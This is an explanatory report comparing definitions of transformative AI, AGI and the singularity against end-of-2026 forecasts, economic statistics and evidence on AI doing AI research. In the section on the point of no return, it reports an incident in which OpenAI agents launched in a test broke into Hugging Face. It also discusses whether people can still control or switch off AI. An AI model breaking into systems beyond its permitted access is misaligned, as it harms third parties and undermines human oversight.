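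Anthropic's working paper on economic scenarios addresses a similar question using a model instead of a panel. If AI changes the economy only modestly, it adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year. That final rate passes Nadella's 10% test, but the scenario's average growth of about 9% a year does not. The paper also includes a survey of American adults, whose median answers imply a GDP 8% higher by 2030 and 4% fewer people in cognitive jobs.

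In a different comparison, most of the disagreement was about AI's abilities. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the research. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5% of American workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the strength of this link is very similar in both groups.

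Karger and colleagues found the reverse among experts, who agreed more about AI progress than about its effects. Both findings can be right, because people who follow AI closely may roughly agree on where the technology is going but disagree about economics, while insiders and the public may start with different views of the technology. Anthropic's staff are an unusual comparison group, though, because they have a stake in the company's success and many of them do the kind of work that AI does best. Part of the gap in what people expect for their own jobs may therefore come from differences between the jobs.

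### What a question needs in order to resolve

A forecasting site resolves a question by declaring the answer and scoring the forecasters. To do that, it needs an event that outsiders can observe, a date or deadline, and a person or published source to decide doubtful cases, and "When will AI transform the world?" includes none of these.

Metaculus runs two questions that define general AI by lists of tests. To be "weakly general", a single system must pass for human in a typed conversation, under a fairly easy version of the Turing test, and solve at least 90% of a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also score better than about three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The question about the "first general" system sets harder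 tests. The conversation lasts two hours, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also do very well on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from the instructions.

In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one, with more than 1,700 forecasters on each question. Only the stronger system's test requires a robot, which explains some of the four-year gap. Sarma and colleagues note that forecast timelines on Metaculus have fallen from about 50 years to five, even for questions that include robotics.

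These tests don't measure a system's effects. A system could replace half the office workers in a country, and the weaker question would stay open if nobody had tested the system on the game. Both questions also require a public announcement, so an AI that a government kept secret would not count. Each of these rules makes the question easier to settle but less relevant to what people want to know when they ask it.

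Another way to settle a vague question is to appoint judges. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks experts to predict what the panel will later say. This lets the institute ask about detailed scenarios that no single statistic would capture. But the answers are easy to misread. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. It corrected the wording after criticism, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* explains. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say the world most resembled the rapid scenario.

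The two statements agree only if all the panelists will judge progress the same way. If an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects about 23% of the panelists to mistake it for rapid, she should answer about 23%, even though she gives rapid progress no chance. When panelists judge the outcome, the forecast also depends on how people will use words in 2030, a dependence that a checkable test was supposed to avoid.

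### Forecasts made in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel also gave dates for AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The experts therefore gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their unconditional median would be later.

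Two sources from September and October are closer to the other end of the range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers. The sample is too small for the poll to be strong evidence, but the poll is recent and defines its terms.

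| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from about 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, as judged by most panelists | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
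| Wiblin, July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | "Imaginable" in 2027, "plausible" in 2028; no probabilities |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes four tests | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general" AI passes harder tests, including robotics | Median October 2032 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, September 2026 | Most AI research and development work automated | "Within a few years" |
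| Cybernews poll in Playtech, October 2026 | AI able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 47% say it exists or will within two years; 66% say within five |

Kokotajlo and the LEAP experts come closest to forecasting the same event. His standard is mostly harder, because top experts outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, although "virtually all" allows a few exceptions that "every" does not. Yet his date is 20 years earlier, and the condition on the panel's date makes the true gap wider. The wording cannot explain that gap, so they must expect different things from AI. The 2050 date and the Cybernews poll, by contrast, are little evidence for or against each other. An AI could do a wide range of intellectual tasks well while failing at dozens of occupations, so a respondent could consistently expect AI to do those tasks by 2030 but not to master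 those occupations until after 2050.

Forecasts in some rows constrain each other even though they concern different events. AI research is a cognitive task, so AI that matches top experts at virtually all such tasks could very probably do AI research. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's median should therefore expect fully automated AI research to be possible by about 2030 at the latest, which fits Wiblin's view. The reverse does not follow, since an AI could automate AI research and still be poor at legal work. Ord's date does not support this kind of inference because his event includes an actual doubling of progress, which could come long after AI is able to cause it. Wiblin's adjectives cannot be compared with anyone's median, because a person can find a date plausible and still think it unlikely.

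The medians also make the forecasters look more certain than they are. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely single year, but he gives only a 27% chance that his event will have happened by then, and a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. His 80% range includes Ord's median, both Metaculus dates and the LEAP experts' 2050.

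## What each definition says about AI at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, AI meets the least demanding definitions of transformative AI but falls far short of those based on economic growth. Statistical offices and international organisations publish good evidence on growth, productivity and jobs. The evidence on AI research is weaker because much of it comes from companies that sell AI. It is even harder to judge whether people are losing the ability to control AI, because there is no accepted way to measure this.

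### Growth

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 industrialised countries, expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast 3.1% for 2026 in October, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The year is not quite over, so these projections may still change a little, but no ordinary revision could raise them to Cotra's lower figure of 20%, which is more than six times as high.

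Growth might have slowed even more without AI. The war in Iran made oil and gas much more expensive in 2026, and IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage. But the boom is concentrated in the United States and China, which account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment.

American growth looks stronger. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a year. Growth in the third quarter itself was about 1.06%, since 1.0106^4 ≈ 1.043.

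The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, before revising it to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upgrade to consumer spending and to business investment driven by software and the construction of AI infrastructure. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) adds that the revision to investment came mainly from new estimates of software prices, and that the bureau may change the figure again on 23 December. The revision of 0.9 percentage points equals the acceleration that Cotra's figures give for the whole Industrial Revolution, measured as the difference between growth rates. A change to a price index could therefore affect whether a single quarter meets that low threshold.

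A single quarter's growth is poor evidence anyway. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, fits a simple statistical model to American quarterly growth since the end of 2020 and calculates the range in which 99% of later quarters should fall if nothing fundamental has changed. A quarter at 5% falls inside that range, so it would not show that anything had changed. A quarter at 10% falls far outside it and would be strong evidence of something unusual, such as AI or a rapid recovery from a crisis. The third quarter's 4.3% is well within the range, and the rate had already swung from 0.1% to 4% and back to 0.2% during 2025. The OECD expects American growth of 2.5% for 2026 as a whole, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026).

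Kurzweil now argues that GDP misses most of the value of digital products, which would mean that a transformation could be real but missing from GDP. This would also help explain why growth has rarely reached the rate he thought possible. In 2001 he wrote that the American economy could grow by more than 3.5% a year, but between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004, during a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. One estimate he uses values the time people spent on Facebook in 2015 at some $230 billion, based on the minimum wage, compared with the company's American revenue of about $8 billion.

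FAI doubts that economists take this method seriously, but finds the general idea plausible. It suggests that AI could also improve life without raising growth if better games and entertainment drew people away from paid work, as one study found video games had done with young men.

Neither argument comes close to showing that AI has met Cotra's threshold. World output is more than $100 trillion a year. Raising growth from about 3% to 20% would require unmeasured benefits to rise by some $17 trillion every year, about 74 times Kurzweil's figure for Facebook.

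### Productivity

American output per hour of work rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the same agency, reports that output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

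The threshold that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors proposed is in total factor productivity (TFP), so it needs a conversion. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment as well as because TFP rises. If capital earns a third of all income,

growth of output per hour = TFP growth + 1/3 × growth of capital per hour.

As long as capital per hour is growing, TFP must be growing by less than 2.1% a year. If TFP growth has historically averaged 1%, the threshold is at least 3%, and the economy has not reached it. Adding the 0.3 percentage points that Epoch AI thinks official growth figures miss because of Nvidia would still leave TFP growth below the threshold.

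With a historical average of 0.5%, the result is less obvious, because tripling it gives only 1.5%. TFP growth could be that high if capital per hour grew by no more than 1.8% a year, because (2.1 − 1.5) × 3 = 1.8. Such slow capital growth seems doubtful during an investment boom. AI would also have to be the cause, and the period of faster productivity growth began three years before ChatGPT appeared. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and only if people use it more widely and intensively. That is less than the full point needed to triple an average of 0.5%. The threshold is therefore unmet on either average, though by a much smaller margin on the lower one.

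Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the productivity release, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0% over the year, about half as fast as output per hour. Nordhaus proposed watching for a steady rise in the share that goes to owners of capital as an early sign of a singularity, and Growiec and colleagues expect labour's share to fall precipitously once AI can do all essential work. The record low is consistent with an AI-driven shift from labour to capital, but it is only weak evidence for one, because firms can keep a larger share of income for other reasons, such as weak competition for workers.

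### Use, jobs and revenue

AI is widely used, but most people don't use it intensively. Fewer than 10% of individuals use AI for work every day, according to a new OECD survey cited by the organisation's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, in The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026). The survey also found that most firms that had adopted AI had not reorganised their work around it. Factories with electric motors were in a similar position before their owners redesigned the buildings. Meanwhile, American investment in digital technology is well above its dot-com peak as a share of GDP. So far, spending on building AI has affected the economy more than other firms' use of it.

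American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). These losses don't by themselves show that AI is replacing workers. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). Fewer people are looking for work because of retirements and tighter immigration policy, and some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

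AI is creating some of the new jobs. Factories cut 113,000 jobs in 2025 but added 101,000 in the first ten months of 2026. Over the same periods, construction firms went from a small loss to a gain of 95,000. Part of the reason is spending on data-centre construction, which reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the pace a year earlier. These jobs may not last if the building boom ends. The OECD has found no evidence so far that AI has reduced overall employment.

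The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimates that AI will eventually affect about 40% of jobs worldwide. Her figure isn't directly comparable to Karnofsky's threshold of half of all jobs, because it includes jobs that AI makes better or worse as well as those it eliminates, while Karnofsky's test requires AI to be able to do the work unaided.

Of the economic measures, revenue makes AI look most extraordinary. Wiblin calculates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over the six months before his July recording, and Anthropic's alone at 8,400% over five and a half months. If Anthropic kept growing at that rate, its revenue would equal current world GDP in early 2028, so the rate will probably fall. He thought the two companies were on track for combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026.

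These are not official statistics. An annualised revenue figure is usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve, so when sales are rising it overstates what a company has earned in a year. Even $200 billion is less than 0.2% of world output. The revenue does settle an older argument about whether AI is useful, because customers would be unlikely to pay so much for something they found useless. Wiblin also reports that the rent for an AI chip released in 2022 has risen by half since December 2025, although better chips are available. That suggests demand for AI is growing faster than the supply of computing power.

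AI's performance on tasks makes it very unlikely that AI could do the work that earned more than half of the world's wages in 2016, though none of these figures measures this directly. The best systems often complete programming tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours. METR's rule of thumb is that when an AI succeeds half the time on a group of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. A company can let the AI retry the tasks it sometimes completes, but needs a person for the ones it never completes.

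Programming is also what AI does best. Wiblin says AI still struggles to run a business, including a real café and a shop where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Even if AI did every fully remote American job, those jobs would account for just under half of American wages, and today's systems can't do all of them.

### How much of AI research AI does

Anthropic says its AI model Claude writes about 80% of the company's code, but writing code is only one part of AI research. Wiblin points out that as AI takes over the coding, staff spend less and less of their time on it. The remaining work may include long, untidy projects with no quick way to check progress, and AI could be worse at those for many years.

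Comparisons with human programmers can also make AI look more capable than it is. The people METR hires to time its tasks have never seen the software before, whereas a company would give the work to someone who knows it well. Wiblin thinks such a person might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time.

Anthropic reported a broader measure in September 2026: Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they overestimated Claude's contribution, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The rise is so large that some real change seems likely, but the exact share is less reliable.

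Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are consistent. Suppose that Claude takes over 26% of the time a project needs and does that part instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35.

To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over work that accounts for at least half of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the share of work that Claude leads may differ from the share of time it saves.

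PASTA requires AI to do essentially all the human work of research across science and technology, including AI research. An AI that leads a quarter of the work in one company, in the field where AI is easiest to apply, is far from that. AI has also produced impressive results in other fields. For example, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. But mathematics needs no laboratory, so this result is weak evidence of whether AI can run a trial of a new drug.

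### The verdicts

The table applies seven definitions to this evidence. "Not testable yet" means that no available evidence could settle the question.

| Definition | Bar | Evidence at the end of 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | A practically irreversible change in one domain | Programmers hand over whole projects to AI; Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code | Met, in software development |
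| General-purpose technology | Many uses, wide spillovers and continuing improvement | Many uses and rapid improvement, but fewer than 10% of people use AI daily for work | Disputed |
| TFP at 3 to 5 times its average | TFP growth of 3–5% a year, if the average is 1% | American output per hour up 2.1% in a year, from all causes | Not met |
| 20–30% growth | World output growing about ten times as fast as today | World growth of about 3.2% | Not met |
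| Half of 2016 wages | AI able to do the work behind over half of wages, unaided and at similar cost | Unreliable on long tasks, weak at running a business and unable to do most physical work | Not met |
| PASTA | AI able to do essentially all the human work of research | Claude "leads" 26% of research and development at Anthropic, under supervision | Not met |
| Point of no return | People can no longer do much to change how advanced AI turns out | People can still switch systems off, but nobody can measure how long that will last | Not testable yet |

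The first verdict relies on how quickly programming has changed. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as slop. Two months later he compared them to a powerful alien tool. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of other programmers had the same experience that December, when they found they could leave a model to build a whole game or app.

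The change is recent, so calling it "practically irreversible" is a prediction. Firms could go back to writing code by hand, but they would give up a large saving while their competitors kept it. No group seems to have both the power and the will to make every firm go back. Growiec and colleagues say AI has already had economic effects in narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, but they call its effects elsewhere disappointing so far.

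### Disputes about timing

The dispute about general-purpose technology is mostly about timing. Growiec and colleagues call generative AI a general-purpose technology because it can automate human cognitive work on a large scale, though they also describe its effects as disappointing. They explain the delay partly by a "J-curve", in which productivity often dips after a new technology arrives, because firms first spend time and money on reorganising, and rises later.

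Someone who calls a technology general-purpose only once its effects appear could accept every fact in that account and still say that AI is not one yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme is based on the change a system could cause, so it would already place today's AI at the middle level if AI can spread through the economy as electricity did. Convergence Analysis's definition uses the verb "causes", so that potential would not be enough. People using these two definitions could agree on the OECD's figures for daily use and still reach different conclusions.

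Low growth does not settle whether AI is transformative, since electricity and computers did not visibly raise America's growth rate either. The most useful evidence would be a change in how firms work. If most firms had reorganised around AI by 2030 and productivity had still not improved, the J-curve would be much harder to defend as an explanation for low growth.

Cotra's threshold leaves less room for the same dispute. Because her definition assumes full use, low recorded growth does not strictly rule out TAI. A forecaster could claim that today's models would raise growth tenfold if every firm used them fully. That is a factual claim, and the available evidence is strongly against it. The OECD's estimate for wider and more intensive use is 0.6 points at most. In Epoch AI's model, growth exceeded 20% only with both an AI that could do all remote work and the more optimistic assumption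 about bottlenecks.

### Whether the point of no return has passed

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus thinks people can still switch AI off. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He notes that a person at OpenAI had launched the agents as part of a test, without the company's usual safeguards, and that a physical barrier between the agents and the internet would have stopped them.

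All of this suggests that people could have prevented the break-in, but it gives less reason to think they will prevent the next one. Someone launched the agents, but that does not show that anyone controlled what they did afterwards. Marcus accepts that some AI is poorly controlled, but says this is nothing new.

He also says that people choose not to switch AI off mainly because of greed. If so, people can restrain AI, but few of those who can do it want to, as in Kokotajlo's example of an economy that depends too heavily on AI for politicians to slow it down. But more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, asking for an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for managing the speed of AI development. The signatures show that many of them think the existing tools are inadequate and that there is time to build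 better ones.

The dispute is about future facts. Whether a government can still act depends on what it will be willing to do after an accident, how fast algorithms improve and whether rival countries cooperate.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some researchers say AI has already crossed a different threshold, AGI. Growiec and colleagues cite several works as evidence that today's language and reasoning models qualify. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the case in 2023, as did Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. For these claims, Growiec and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

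That is a fairly low bar, because it does not require AI to be good at everything or to hold a job. Growiec and his co-authors can therefore accept that AGI may exist while saying that the transformation in Karnofsky's definition "has not occurred yet".

Some FAI scholars think Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already counts as AGI on a loose definition. But FAI says the usual definition requires AI to do any cognitive task better than the best human, and it thinks a fully reliable AI remote worker is clearly some way off.

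Marcus uses a standard close to the strict one. Eighteen months before writing, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his own count, AI can now do at most two of them. That is decent evidence against AGI in the strict sense, although Marcus has a stake in the bet. It does not refute Chen and colleagues, because an AI can match people on a wide range of tasks and still fail eight very hard ones. They disagree mostly because Chen and colleagues compare AI with an ordinary person, while Marcus compares it with the best humans.

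### Claims that the singularity has arrived

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, have both said that the singularity has arrived or begun. Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, neither has said what he means by the word, so he tries several definitions himself:

- Technological change has escaped human control. Marcus says it has not, because people can still switch the systems off.
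- People have merged with AI through links between brains and computers and become much cleverer, as Kurzweil expects. Nobody has done this.
- Nobody can see into the future any more. Marcus doubts that this point has come either.
- A machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, as in I. J. Good's account of an intelligence explosion. Marcus calls the idea that this has happened laughable.

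The second and fourth definitions are clearly unmet. The first depends on the unresolved question about control, and the third is too vague to test, since people have always been bad at predicting the future. Altman and Musk could reply that they mean the start of a process, such as AI helping to build better AI. Anthropic's figures somewhat support that weaker claim. But a process that has only begun may stall, and calling its first stage the singularity applies the word to much less than Good or Kurzweil described.

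Marcus also notes that some large employers that had held back from hiring, partly because they expected AI to do more of the work, are adding staff again. *The Wall Street Journal* reports that some executives attribute the change to AI's costs and limitations. This counts against the claim that AI can already replace most office workers. It is weaker evidence against a singularity, because an intelligence explosion could begin inside an AI company while other firms were still hiring.

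Musk has made one prediction that can be checked against official statistics. FAI reported in January 2026 that he had forecast double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon guessed that American growth would exceed 5% in 2027. Under FAI's model, a quarter with growth just above 5% could be due to luck rather than the effects of AI that Roon expects, but a quarter at 10% would be hard to attribute to luck. The latest official growth figure is 4.3%, and the deadline for Musk's double-digit forecast passes by the middle of 2027.
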